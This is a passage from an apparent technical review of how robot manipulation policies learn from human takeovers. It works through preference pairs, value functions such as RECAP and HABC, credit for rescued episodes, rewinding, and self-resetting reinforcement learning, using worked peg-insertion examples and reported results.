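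One possible reason is that late corrections contain many recoveries. Among policies trained by imitation, those that learned from late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful episodes, compared with 21 for those that learned from early ones. A policy that learns to prefer lifting over pushing could easily apply that preference to pegs that aren't jammed. Another possible reason is that, in a mixture, the preferred recovery from one episode may resemble a rejected movement from another. The experiment does not test either explanation.

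### The missing outcome

PHIL restores the second action but not its outcome. At 12 seconds, it records that the policy would have pushed and the operator lifted, but not whether the push would have seated the peg. A person comparing two written answers can read both in full before choosing. Here the operator sees the result of one action and has to imagine the result of the other, using a drawing that shows the gripper's path but not the force on the rim.

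Each way of making pairs from takeovers gives something up:

| What the correction competes with | Same starting state? | Did the robot execute the rejected action? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's actions before the takeover | No | Yes |
| The policy's prediction with added noise | Yes | No |
| The policy's own prediction | Yes | No |
| The robot's earlier attempt, after a person rebuilds the scene | Approximately | Yes |

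Wu and colleagues use the last approach, which costs additional human work at each takeover.

Without the outcome, the label rests on the assumption that the person's action was better. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes only that a correction is more acceptable than the robot's planned continuation, not that it is the best behaviour. Even this assumption can be wrong. If people's actions beat the robot's only as often as in the simulated study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, between 30% and 48% of the labels would be wrong. The error rate is probably lower for PHIL, because its operators could see the real scene and the planned path, and its pairs compare 1.5 seconds of movement instead of single actions.

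PHIL's rule for rejection adds another source of error. It treats continued human control as a sign that the operator dislikes the current plan, but Tang and Zhi found that operators kept steering after the problem was solved. If the peg is free at 14 seconds and the operator keeps control until 16, several good plans may enter the data as rejected.

The labels also become less certain further into the future. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies the preference from a takeover to states the robot is predicted to reach next. In its theory, a longer horizon covers more of the risky states but makes more of the labels wrong.

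Such pairs can also be made after deployment. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes each recorded state from a takeover, runs a frozen copy of the policy on it, and compares the first ten actions the policy produces with the person's next ten. The paper points out that the two sequences can follow different paths from the same starting state. The person watches the peg move and adjusts each action, while the policy chooses all ten from the first image. Some of the person's advantage may come from this feedback, which a policy that executes actions in chunks cannot copy.

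The method trains a separate network to score actions and uses it to nudge the policy's output towards higher scores, without changing the policy itself. The comparisons only rank actions, so they don't limit how far a nudge should go. Two extra training terms provide that limit, one by penalising very steep changes in score and the other by keeping the score nearly flat around demonstrated actions. On four real insertion tasks with 200 attempts in total, the success rate was 69% for the original policy, 84.5% after imitating the corrections and 90.5% with the nudges. Imitation accounts for most of the improvement, and the remaining 6 points are a little under two standard errors.

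### Using the rejected action to set a tolerance

A rejected action can be useful even if nobody knows how badly it would have gone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, also query the robot during a takeover and record the action it would have taken. They then use the distance between that action a⁻ and the person's action a⁺ to decide how exactly the policy should copy the person. The acceptable actions are all those a for which

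‖a − a⁺‖ ≤ ρ × ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

where ρ is a fraction between 0 and 1. For a chunk, every action has to satisfy this condition at its own time step.

Suppose the operator moves the peg 4 millimetres to the right where the policy would have left it still, and ρ is 0.5. Any movement that ends within 2 millimetres of the operator's is then acceptable. During training, the current policy proposes new chunks for the recorded observation. If it proposes a 3-millimetre movement, that becomes the training target, but if it proposes 1 millimetre, the method substitutes the operator's 4. The policy therefore trains on its own proposals when they are close enough to the correction. As it improves, its proposals move closer to the operator's movement and the tolerance shrinks.

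This requires a less accurate correction than exact imitation does, because the person's action only has to be near a good one. It still excludes a⁻ whenever ρ is below 1, so it would rule out a push that might have worked. It also allows the same error in every direction. *BEE* (2026) finds that corrections are consistent in some dimensions of movement and variable in others, so it predicts the variation in each dimension and keeps the policy close to the person's action only where people are consistent. For a peg above a hole, sideways position would probably need a tight limit and the speed of the approach a looser one.

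Li and colleagues compared training methods on four simulated tasks with a simulated teacher, whose corrections were either accurate or distorted by random noise. All three methods below used the same kind of diffusion policy.

| Training method | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | 87.8% | 71.1% |
| Imitation plus DPO | 69.1% | 62.1% |
| Set supervision | 91.8% | 86.5% |

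The DPO result resolves the doubt about artificial negatives in the APO experiment, because here the rejected actions were the robot's own, paired with corrections from the same state, and DPO still did worse than plain imitation. Success fell most, from 93.4% to 51.8%, when two arms had to lift an object together. A lack of pairs is therefore only part of the reason DPO transfers poorly to robots.

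Li and colleagues suggest that a comparison constrains too little of the space of possible action chunks. The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred action becomes less likely. Suppose the frozen policy gives the preferred lift a probability of 0.2 and the rejected push 0.4, and training changes these to 0.1 and 0.02. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10 because the push has become much less likely relative to the lift. But the lift's probability has halved, and actions that nobody compared now have 88% of the probability. Wu and colleagues describe the same failure in robots, whose movements can drift far from both the preferred and the rejected action. To prevent this, they penalize large changes in either action's probability, whether up or down, and also train the policy to imitate the preferred action directly.

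PHIL's preference loss has a similar form but worked well with previewed corrections. Its policies had already learned from demonstrations and continued to imitate them, which may have kept the policies from drifting. The collapse on mixed data suggests that this does not always work.

Li and colleagues tested set supervision on a real robot arm, which had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. They trained one policy with set supervision and another by imitation, both on the same 50 demonstrations and 40 episodes with corrections. From difficult starting positions, the set-supervised policy succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts and the imitation policy in 23. Neither had succeeded before the corrections. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison gave set supervision an advantage, because the operator corrected the mistakes of a set-supervised policy. An imitation policy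 might have made different mistakes and needed other corrections.

The method also has practical drawbacks. As with TIDE, a takeover shorter than one chunk yields no complete training example. Generating the training targets took about 38% of the training time.

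## Estimating the value of actions from takeovers and task outcomes

Preference training needs two actions from the same state, but a robot can execute only one. A value function avoids this problem by pooling experience from many similar states. V(s) estimates how well the robot will do from state s if it continues as usual, and Q(s, a) estimates how well it will do if it first takes action a. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action's *advantage*. It is positive when the action leads to better results than usual from that state.

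### Comparing actions from similar states

Suppose the peg has caught the rim in 20 episodes, each time at a slightly different angle, so no two actions were tried from exactly the same state. The next action was another push in 12 episodes, of which 3 succeeded, and a lift in the other 8, of which 6 succeeded. If the jams are similar enough to treat alike, then Q is 3/12 = 0.25 for a push and 6/8 = 0.75 for a lift, and V is 9/20 = 0.45. Subtracting V from Q gives the lift an advantage of +0.30 and the push −0.20. GRPO computes similar scores, but it would need all 20 attempts to start from the same jam.

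A neural network does this pooling automatically, because it gives similar outputs for similar images and actions. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) left a VLA unchanged in simulation, had it propose 32 action chunks at a time and executed the one with the highest estimated value. A value function trained on picking up spatulas helped more with knives, which need a similar grasp, than one trained on boxes.

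A value function can also combine parts of different episodes. In *temporal-difference learning*, the training target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Suppose the robot lifts a tilted peg in one episode and then drops it. In another episode, it starts with the peg already above the hole and inserts it. The lift can still receive a high value, because it led to a state from which the other episode succeeded. *Monte Carlo* estimation instead uses the recorded outcome of each whole episode, so it would count this lift as part of a failure.

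Sparse rewards are one reason these estimates can be wrong. If the only reward comes after 200 commands, temporal-difference learning passes that information back one command at a time, so estimates for the first movements may stay poor for a long time. Monte Carlo estimation uses the reward to update those early estimates immediately, but it needs many episodes to average out luck.

States that look alike to the robot may also differ in ways that affect which action works. Suppose the operator lifts only firmly wedged pegs and leaves loosely caught ones to the robot, which pushes them. Lifts and pushes might then each succeed half the time, and the value function would rate them equally, even if a push could never free a wedged peg. More data of the same kind would not correct this unless the robot could sense how firmly the peg was stuck. If a certain jam has happened only once, its estimated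 value depends on a single outcome.

Untried actions cause a further problem, because a policy that always chooses the highest estimate will tend to choose actions that are overestimated. If nobody has tried any of ten small sideways movements, each has a true success rate of 0.5, and the estimates are typically off by 0.2, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.81. Trying that movement would expose the error, but on a real robot it uses up an attempt and might damage the peg.

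### Corrections as experience in HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, the system that made reinforcement learning with human corrections practical on real arms. HIL-SERL trains a separate small policy for each task. An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the researchers train a classifier to recognise from camera images whether the task is complete. The classifier gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The robot then practises while the operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse.

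Training minimises the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the temporal-difference target, which is computed using a slowly changing copy of Q. The policy learns to choose actions with high Q, with a small bonus for varied actions so that it keeps exploring. Neither objective includes a term for copying corrections. If an operator's clumsy lift doesn't help complete the task, it should end up with a low value.

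HIL-SERL still gives corrections extra influence through the way it stores data. It keeps demonstrations in one buffer and practice experience in another, and draws half of each training batch from each buffer. Corrections go into both buffers, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice buffer. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 5,000 steps of demonstrations and 2,000 of corrections, and the practice buffer holds 50,000 steps, including the same corrections. A correction step then appears in training about eight times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

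After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots succeeded nearly every time on most tasks, which included assembling a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Their success rates were on average 101% higher than with imitation learning from the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. This is a fair comparison of what a given amount of human effort can achieve, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the value function and how much from the robot's additional practice, which imitation learning does not use.

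HIL-SERL has no special protection against overestimating actions that differ from anything a person has done. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, add one. Their system trains a reference policy on successful human experience, and a second network learns a score H(s, a) that is high for actions close to recorded human ones. An action counts as well supported if

H(s, a) ≥ 0.9 × H(s, reference action)

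Within this region, the policy can choose the action with the highest estimated value, with no penalty for departing from the human example. Outside it, the system replaces an action's estimated value with the reference action's value minus the penalty for one step and the squared distance between the two actions. This prevents a network error from ranking an untried sideways movement above the reference action, but it also prevents a better movement from ranking above it if that movement is far from anything people did.

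ReF-HIL also lets the operator mark unrecoverable states. The value function learns to predict only step costs and no success from such a state. If the robot knocks the peg off the workbench, one mark gives that state a low value, and temporal-difference learning passes that low value back to the action that caused the fall. The robot doesn't have to lose the peg many times to learn that this is bad, but it does have to lose it at least once or come across a similar state.

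On five real tasks, ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished at 91.7% to 100%. Overall, it learned faster and succeeded more often than HIL-SERL and human-gated DAgger. *BEE*, which uses the consistency of past corrections to limit what reinforcement learning may change, averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of online data.

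### RECAP labels actions as better or worse than expected

HIL-SERL's way of improving a policy is hard to apply to VLAs that refine an action chunk in several steps, as a diffusion policy does, because training would have to adjust the whole process. RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence used for π*0.6, puts the value estimate into the model's text input instead:

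1. A person marks each episode as a success or failure. Every step costs 1, and a failure adds a large penalty.
2. A smaller network learns V from the recorded outcomes by Monte Carlo estimation. For successful episodes, V is minus the number of steps remaining.
3. The system estimates the advantage of each recorded action chunk from the change in V over the next N steps.
4. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it includes "Advantage: negative".
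5. The VLA learns to predict the recorded actions given these labels. On the robot, the label is always positive.

The estimate in step 3 is

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(state after N steps) − V(current state)

Suppose V is −80 when the peg touches the rim. After one second of pushing (ten commands), the peg has jammed and V is −110. The push has an advantage of −10 − 110 + 80 = −40, so its label is negative. If a one-second lift then raises V from −110 to −60, its advantage is −10 − 60 + 110 = +40, and its label is positive.

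TIDE's labels work in a similar way but record only who produced each action. RECAP's labels let the policy learn from its own best actions and recognise its bad ones. However, RECAP labels every correction as positive, regardless of its estimated value. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can itself be disruptive. They consider corrections useful mainly for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not find alone. If real corrections are as mixed in quality as those in the simulated study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, RECAP will label many poor actions as good.

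RECAP improved most on folding varied laundry and making espresso, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. On a simpler task with T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues compared ways of using the same data. Imitation weighted by advantage succeeded reasonably often, but the robot worked more slowly. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, was stable only with very small updates and performed poorly. RECAP also did worse with only demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous rollouts.

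Some of the improvement did not need takeovers. In T-shirt folding, two rounds, each of 300 autonomous attempts, raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the starting policy often failed to fold a shirt with its collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. When a robot already succeeds occasionally, outcomes alone may be enough to make those successes more common. Each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers. Its speed dropped after the first round and doubled in the second.

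RECAP works in batches. After each round, it trains again from the original pretrained networks, because continuing from the previous round's networks could let errors accumulate. Each round used an average of about 200 hours of computation on an H100 graphics processor.

### Learning while Deploying trains a fleet during operation

*Learning while Deploying* (May 2026) updates a shared VLA while a fleet of 16 robots is working. Four of the robots restocked groceries, which covered four of the eight tasks. The other four tasks were brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, with three robots on each. These long tasks take three to five minutes and have five to eight stages. The robots sent completed episodes to a central computer, which sent back an updated policy every 50 training steps. Four hours of operation produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

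Before this, the system had trained on 652.5 hours of data. About half was successful demonstrations. The rest was successes and failures from earlier policies, plus 188 hours of people deliberately exploring ways the tasks could go wrong.

The value function has to avoid overestimating untried actions without becoming too pessimistic about hard states. For each state, the system therefore learns the whole distribution of Q values among the action chunks recorded in similar states. The training target for a chunk is

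rewards during the chunk + discount × (a high quantile of the next state's distribution)

Suppose the recorded chunks from similar jams have values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. The average is 0.26, but the 90% quantile is 0.7, the value of the best chunk. Every value comes from a chunk that a person or robot executed, so the target does not depend on untried actions. The system uses a lower quantile when the distribution is spread out, because a high value is then less trustworthy.

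To improve the policy, the system calculates how a finished action chunk should change to raise its value. It converts this change into a small training target for each refinement step, while keeping the policy close to a frozen copy trained by imitation. During deployment, training updates only the part of the VLA that generates actions.

The averages below come from the results for the individual tasks. The paper's own versions of RECAP and human-gated DAgger served as baselines.

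| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying, before deployment | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, after deployment | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The grocery scores are success rates. The long-task scores give partial credit. Each stage scores 1 if the robot completed it cleanly, 0.5 if it needed a retry or had a small flaw, and 0 if it failed, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeeded. If a robot had an independent 91% chance of completing each of six stages, it would complete all six in about 57% of attempts.

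On the grocery tasks, imitating corrections worked about as well as any other method. The large differences were on the long tasks, where the methods had different data. Human-gated DAgger used demonstrations and about 60 robot-hours of deployment data. RECAP used demonstrations and two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, with no takeovers. Neither had the earlier failures or exploration data that *Learning while Deploying* started with. Even before deployment, *Learning while Deploying* scored 0.79 on the long tasks, slightly above the RECAP baseline, so its broader starting data may explain part of the gap. The paper doesn't report how many test attempts each score covers or how much of the deployment data came from takeovers.

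In a more informative test of the design, the researchers replaced the learned distribution with a single value estimate and left everything else unchanged. The long-task score after deployment fell from 0.91 to 0.78, so most of the lead over RECAP seems to depend on the distribution. But Korniak and colleagues found that distributional value functions scaled poorly across many simulated tasks, possibly because the tasks had very different ranges of outcomes. They used a different algorithm, so the results don't directly conflict, but the choice between a distribution and a single estimate probably needs testing for each system.

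The method has no explicit model of safety. A broken teacup would count against an action only if it made the episode fail, and it would then count no more than any other failure.

### Credit for a rescued episode

All these methods learn from the outcome of an episode, which can mislead them if a person intervened to rescue the task. In the peg episode, the operator freed the peg at 12 seconds and the task succeeded. If every action gets equal credit for that success, the push that jammed the peg is valued as highly as the lift that freed it.

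Suppose the robot jams the peg 20 times. In ten cases nobody helps, and it succeeds twice. In the other ten the operator steps in, and all ten succeed. The average success rate after a jam is 12/20 = 0.6, but the robot's rate without help is only 0.2. Training on these outcomes does little to teach the robot to avoid jams. It can also undervalue a good correction if the robot later fails.

The size of this problem depends on how the value function learns. Monte Carlo estimation uses the rescued outcome as recorded, and Luo, Wang and colleagues note that methods based on recorded outcomes can raise the value of mistakes made before a rescue. In RECAP, a jam that operators always fix would lower the estimated value only by the extra time it takes, so pushing might look only slightly worse than a good action. HIL-SERL's one-step target is less affected, because it uses the action the policy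 would take next instead of the one the operator took. If the policy would keep pushing, the operator's lift doesn't directly raise the value of the first push.

Before deployment, *Learning while Deploying* adds up rewards over ten chunks for each target, because a five-minute task has about 300 one-second chunks and longer targets pass the final outcome back faster. During deployment, it uses one chunk at a time because longer targets worked less well. The paper suggests that the longer targets often crossed from the robot's actions into a person's.

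Even then, the high quantile may come from an operator's lift, which would make the push that caused the jam look nearly harmless. At 30 commands a second and a discount of 0.9999 per command, a four-second rescue lowers the value by only about 1%. This estimate is reasonable if the policy soon learns to free the peg itself, but too optimistic if it doesn't.

RLIF avoids the problem by penalising the takeover and ignoring the outcome. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, use the outcome but restrict which actions it applies to. Their method, HABC, applies the outcome label to every action in an episode without takeovers. If there was a takeover, HABC labels only the robot's actions after the last takeover.

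HABC trains two value estimates. The first, p, is the probability of success and learns only from robot actions with outcome labels. The second is the number of steps left until success and learns from successful attempts, including corrections. From each estimate, HABC calculates an advantage for every step, called A_v for the probability and A_e for speed. It then imitates the robot's successful actions with the weight

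1 + tanh( (1 − p) × A_v + p × A_e )

When success is uncertain, an action's weight depends mostly on whether the action made success more likely, but when success is nearly assured, it depends mostly on speed. Suppose the robot pushes the peg and jams it, then lifts it free without help, moving at the expected speed throughout. If the push lowers the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.2, its weight is 0.4. If the lift raises the probability back to 0.5, its weight is 1.8. A_v, the change in the log-odds of success, is about −1.39 for the push and +1.39 for the lift. Failed attempts get a weight of 0 but are still used to train the probability estimate. Corrections start with a weight of 1.

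Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks with two arms and soft objects, with 50 attempts per result:

| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, first phase | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| HABC, best result after more rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

In the first phase, HABC beat the other online methods on all three tasks with the same amount of training, which makes this the fairer comparison. The final figures also reflect additional data and the choice of the best version of the policy, so they show what the full process achieved but not how much better HABC is than other methods.

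The experiments did not test the credit rule separately. The nearest comparison is between HABC without its speed estimate and a baseline without the rule, but the baseline also used a hard cutoff instead of gradual weights, so either difference could explain the result.

The rule may also introduce its own bias. In these experiments, operators rescued about half of the failing attempts by completing the task themselves. The robot did nothing after the last takeover, so these episodes produced no outcome labels. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed without help, operators rescue 30 and the other 30 fail. The value function is then trained on 70 labelled attempts with a success rate of 57%, while the robot's real success rate is 40%. Treating each takeover as a failure of the robot's preceding actions would remove this bias, but it would also penalise the robot whenever a cautious operator stepped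 in unnecessarily.

### When the correction itself starts badly

HABC's boundaries depend on who had control, which works best when people correct the robot competently from the first moment, but people controlling a humanoid often can't. *ROVE* (2026) describes a robot with two dexterous hands and 50 dimensions of movement. A supervisor pauses the policy, and an operator wearing motion-capture equipment tries to match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hand back or take time to adjust.

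ROVE therefore splits an episode with a takeover into the autonomous rollout, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It puts a penalty of 500 steps at the end of the adaptation, which lowers the values of both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling before it. The recovery can still get high values because it comes after the penalty. Unlike RECAP, ROVE also uses the value function to choose which parts of the recovery to label as positive.

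ROVE trains its value function to be optimistic by penalizing underestimates more than overestimates. Suppose four similar jams led to outcomes of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Ordinary training would estimate their value as the average, 0.25. If underestimates counted nine times as much, the estimate would be 0.75. One good recovery can therefore give a state a high value, even if most operators handled it badly. But that recovery may have been lucky, and ROVE can't easily distinguish a good action from good luck because it estimates only V, the value of a state, and not the value of each action.

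But estimating only V lets ROVE also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands, which contain no robot actions. Training on these videos made the value function better at recognising that a half-erased whiteboard was unfinished.

Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard, with 20 attempts per evaluation, and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster, with 30 attempts per evaluation. Human-gated DAgger, which imitated all the human actions, did worse than the starting policy on both tasks and often hesitated.

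The timing of the penalty may matter, but the evidence is weak. Moving it to the start of the takeover gave 50% success on the whiteboard, compared with 80% for the standard version. That test also used a longer planning horizon for the value function, which by itself reduced success to 65%. The remaining difference, 10 successes out of 20 compared with 13, could easily be chance.

### Reinforcement learning compared with simpler imitation

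The results so far favour value functions, but most comparisons change several things at once. In the fleet experiment, human-gated DAgger beat RECAP at packing shoes (0.90 to 0.70) but lost to it at brewing tea (0.60 to 0.84). The ROVE result partly tests whether to imitate an operator's fumbling, which a team could cut from the data without any reinforcement learning.

The two approaches also overlap, because HABC and RECAP both train the policy to predict recorded actions, as imitation does, and use value estimates only to weight or label those actions. It is still unclear how much a learned value adds in these methods over simpler rules such as "imitate successful episodes" or "give takeovers more weight". None of the fleet, HABC or ROVE experiments included Sirius, which uses a fixed rule of this kind.

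Korniak and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They had a VLA practise picking up objects in up to 144 simulated combinations of objects and rooms, then improved it in different ways. When training covered several tasks, using a value function to choose among the original policy's proposed actions did 15 to 21 percentage points better than imitating the successful attempts. Training the policy to produce high-value actions did 43 to 50 points better than imitation. This training also improved performance on unfamiliar objects by up to 39 points over the original policy, although it made the robot much worse at picking up wine bottles.

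This is strong evidence that using values can improve on filtering by success. But the experiments ran in a simulator, where practice is easy to collect and outcomes are reliable, and they included no takeovers. Corrections might narrow the gap between the two methods, because they show good actions in the states where the robot fails. They might also widen it if the corrections are poor or if rescued episodes distort the values. Testing this would require training both kinds of method on the same demonstrations, takeovers and failures from real robots, with the same amount of operator time.

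## Rewinding, self-resetting and imagined rollouts

A value function gets by with states that merely resemble one another. Other approaches try to recover more of what a simulator gains from state restoration. The robot can retrace its path to an earlier position, learn to put the scene back in order by itself, or practise in a learned prediction of the scene. They help with different kinds of irreversibility:

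| Approach | Unrepeatable states | Unrecoverable states | Irreparable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewinding | Returns the arm, but not always the objects | No help, unless a person also fixes the scene | No help |
| Self-resetting | Returns the scene roughly to a useful starting point | Assumes that there are none | No help |
| Imagined rollouts | Allow many attempts from one recorded state, if the predictions are right | Cannot occur during imagined practice | Cannot occur during imagined practice |

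### Rewinding the arm

In *Genie Centurion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) gave the operator of a two-armed robot a rewind button on a virtual-reality controller. The robot stores its positions from the last three seconds. When a step goes wrong, the operator holds the button down until the arms are back at a suitable earlier position, then takes control and does the step correctly. Another button returns control to the policy. The operator can also take over without rewinding. The policy is trained only on the stretches under human control, so it doesn't learn the rewinding movement.

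In the peg episode, a three-second rewind would be just enough if the operator triggered it at 12 seconds. The arm would return to its position at 9 seconds, with the peg above the hole and a millimetre too far left. An operator who reacted at 15 seconds could only get back to 12, when the peg had already jammed.

Even a long enough buffer restores only the robot. If q is the arm's position and x is the position and condition of the objects, then rewinding by k steps changes the state from

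(q at time t, x at time t) to (q at time t − k, x′)

where x′ is however the objects end up. If the gripper holds the peg firmly, the peg comes along. But it may have turned in the gripper when it hit the rim, and any dent in the rim remains. If the gripper has dropped the peg, the arm goes back empty. Pushing shows the problem most plainly. An arm that has pushed a block 5 centimetres away and then retraces its path leaves the block where it is, because the gripper can push the block without holding it.

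Rewinding a robot's arm does not put back the objects it has moved, as Wang and colleagues show in a sandwich task. The robot put a slice of ham in the wrong place and the operator rewound the arm, but the ham stayed put and the operator had to grasp it again. The correction was useful because it taught the robot to pick up ham from an unusual spot, but it was not a second attempt from the earlier state.

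The system was tested on making a sandwich, inserting a connector, heating food in a microwave and typing. Each task began with 20 demonstrations, and operators added 20 corrected trajectories per round until the average score, which included partial credit for unfinished attempts, passed 0.9. The final scores averaged 0.93, compared with 0.38 for ordinary demonstrations and 0.53 for demonstrations in which people deliberately disturbed the scene. The final sandwich policy was trained on 120 trajectories, while the two it was compared with were trained on 100. With 100 each, the sandwich scores were 0.81 for the system, 0.45 for ordinary demonstrations and 0.53 for disturbed ones.

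Much of this advantage may come from the takeovers and not the rewinding. Wang and colleagues compared the two directly on the sandwich task, with ten trials per result:

| Starting policy | Direct takeover | Rewind, then correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% success | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% success | 0.84 | 0.91 |

They suggest that a weak policy needs examples of recovery, which rewinding removes from the data. A strong policy seldom needs to recover and benefits more from examples of doing the step right the first time. The better score in each row matches a score from the main sandwich experiment, 0.69 after the first round of corrections and 0.91 after the last. So the main experiment probably used direct takeovers at first and added rewinding later.

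### Recovering before correcting

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the person do the rewinding and trains the policy to imitate it. It splits a takeover into two segments by comparing where each one ends with the original demonstrations. A *recovery segment* ends in a state like those from earlier in the demonstrations, and a *corrective segment* ends in a state like those from later. With the jammed peg, the person lifts it clear and holds it above the block in the recovery segment, then centres and inserts it in the corrective segment.

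Operators follow two rules:

1. Every takeover starts with a recovery segment and continues with a corrective segment that completes the current step of the task.
2. The episode ends when the takeover does.

A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the grippers usually were during the demonstrations, so the operator knows which positions count as familiar. Because a person does the recovery, they can move the objects as well as the arm. They could put the ham back where it came from, for example, although the scene would still only approximately match the earlier one.

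The second rule excludes later steps of the task from the data when a person helped the robot reach them, since the policy might never reach them that way on its own. In simulation, ending episodes early gave better results for the same amount of human data. But the rule suits data collection better than deployment, where stopping early leaves the job unfinished. A business could presumably let the robot finish and discard the recording from the point where the episode would have ended.

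Hu and colleagues argue that recovery is easier to learn than the task. A peg can be almost anywhere above the block and still be in a good position for another try, whereas insertion may have to be right to within a millimetre. A robot that can back up reliably doesn't need to insert the peg reliably, because it can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the robot gets back to a good position after a failed try with probability r, its eventual chance of success is

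p / (1 − r × (1 − p))

With p = 0.5, the chance of eventual success is 50% if the robot never recovers, 91% if it recovers nine times out of ten, and 100% if it always recovers and has unlimited time. If one failed try in ten knocks the peg off the workbench, practice at backing up cannot raise the figure above 91%. The formula also assumes that tries are independent, but a policy that stops too far left because of the lighting may make the same mistake every time.

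With 5 hours of data, RaC succeeded in 78.3% of 60 attempts at using two robot arms to put a shirt on a hanger and hang it up. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75.0%. The two groups used different robots and set-ups, so the eighteen-fold difference is only a rough indication. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC matched ordinary demonstrations with at most half as much data and consistently beat human-gated DAgger. They ended a test attempt as soon as the robot made an irrecoverable mistake, so the scores reflect the limit that r places on retrying.

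The make-up of the data is the best evidence that recovery matters. In the simulated task, operators who had no rule about recovering recorded between three and ten times as many corrective frames as recovery frames, and recovery became rarer in later rounds. With RaC, the ratio of corrective to recovery frames stayed between one and two. Recovery is even rarer in ordinary demonstrations. In a sample of DROID, a large public dataset of robot demonstrations, only 3.68% of episodes included a recovery.

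Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later rounds made more recovery movements in their successful attempts and succeeded more often. They compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But later policies had also trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show how much the extra recovery movements contributed to the higher success rate.

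The results of *RaC* and *Genie Centurion* are compatible if a weak policy benefits from training on the robot's movement back, though the papers may seem to disagree about whether to go back before correcting. An automatic rewind leaves that movement out of the training data, while a person's recovery segment includes it. Neither paper compared the two kinds of rewinding on the same robot.

### Robots that reset the scene themselves

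Rewinding still requires a person for each failure. In *autonomous reinforcement learning*, the robot practises for long periods without anyone resetting the scene. Sharma and colleagues formally define it as drawing a starting state once and then running indefinitely, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning draws a new starting state for every attempt. At each moment t, the learning algorithm uses everything recorded so far to choose an action to try and to output its current best policy, π_t. The action doesn't have to come from that policy, so a robot that is learning to close a door can spend time opening it again.

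They propose two ways to score such an algorithm. The first assumes that practice and work are separate, and measures how far each policy would fall short of the best one, π*, if somebody put it to work from a normal starting state:

sum over t of [ J(π*) − J(π_t) ]

The first measure, J, is the expected return of one attempt. The second scores a robot that learns on the job by its average reward per step over its whole lifetime. Pulling the peg out of the hole to practise again does not directly lower the first measure, but it can lower the second because it takes time the robot could have spent on useful work. A deployed robot is usually closer to the second case, which makes self-resetting less attractive unless undoing the task is part of the job or the robot has idle time.

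Standard experiments reset the scene every 100 to 1,000 steps, so the robot works alone for a few seconds to a few minutes. Sharma and colleagues consider a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps more realistic. At ten commands a second, a person would reset the scene once every 3 to 28 hours. In their simulated tests, both standard methods and methods designed for practice without resets performed poorly when resets were this rare, and the robot often got stuck in one part of the state space.

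A common solution is to train two policies that take turns. The forward policy inserts the peg, and the backward policy pulls it out and returns it to a starting position. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) also uses the backward policy's value function as a warning. If the value function predicts that the robot could not get back from where the forward policy is heading, the robot aborts the attempt and starts the return early. This can prevent some unrecoverable states, but the robot may have to get stuck a few times before the value function learns which states those are.

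MEDAL (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) trains the backward policy to reach states like those in a few demonstrations, instead of returning all the way to the start. A classifier learns to tell demonstrated states from those the backward policy reaches, and the backward policy earns reward for states that the classifier mistakes for demonstrated ones. The forward policy therefore sometimes starts with the peg right above the hole, where success is easy, and sometimes with it far away. This helps when the only reward comes at the end, because the forward policy succeeds often enough to learn.

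Like any reset, each return is only approximate, so neither method can compare two actions from exactly the same jam. The backward policy's movements also add wear.

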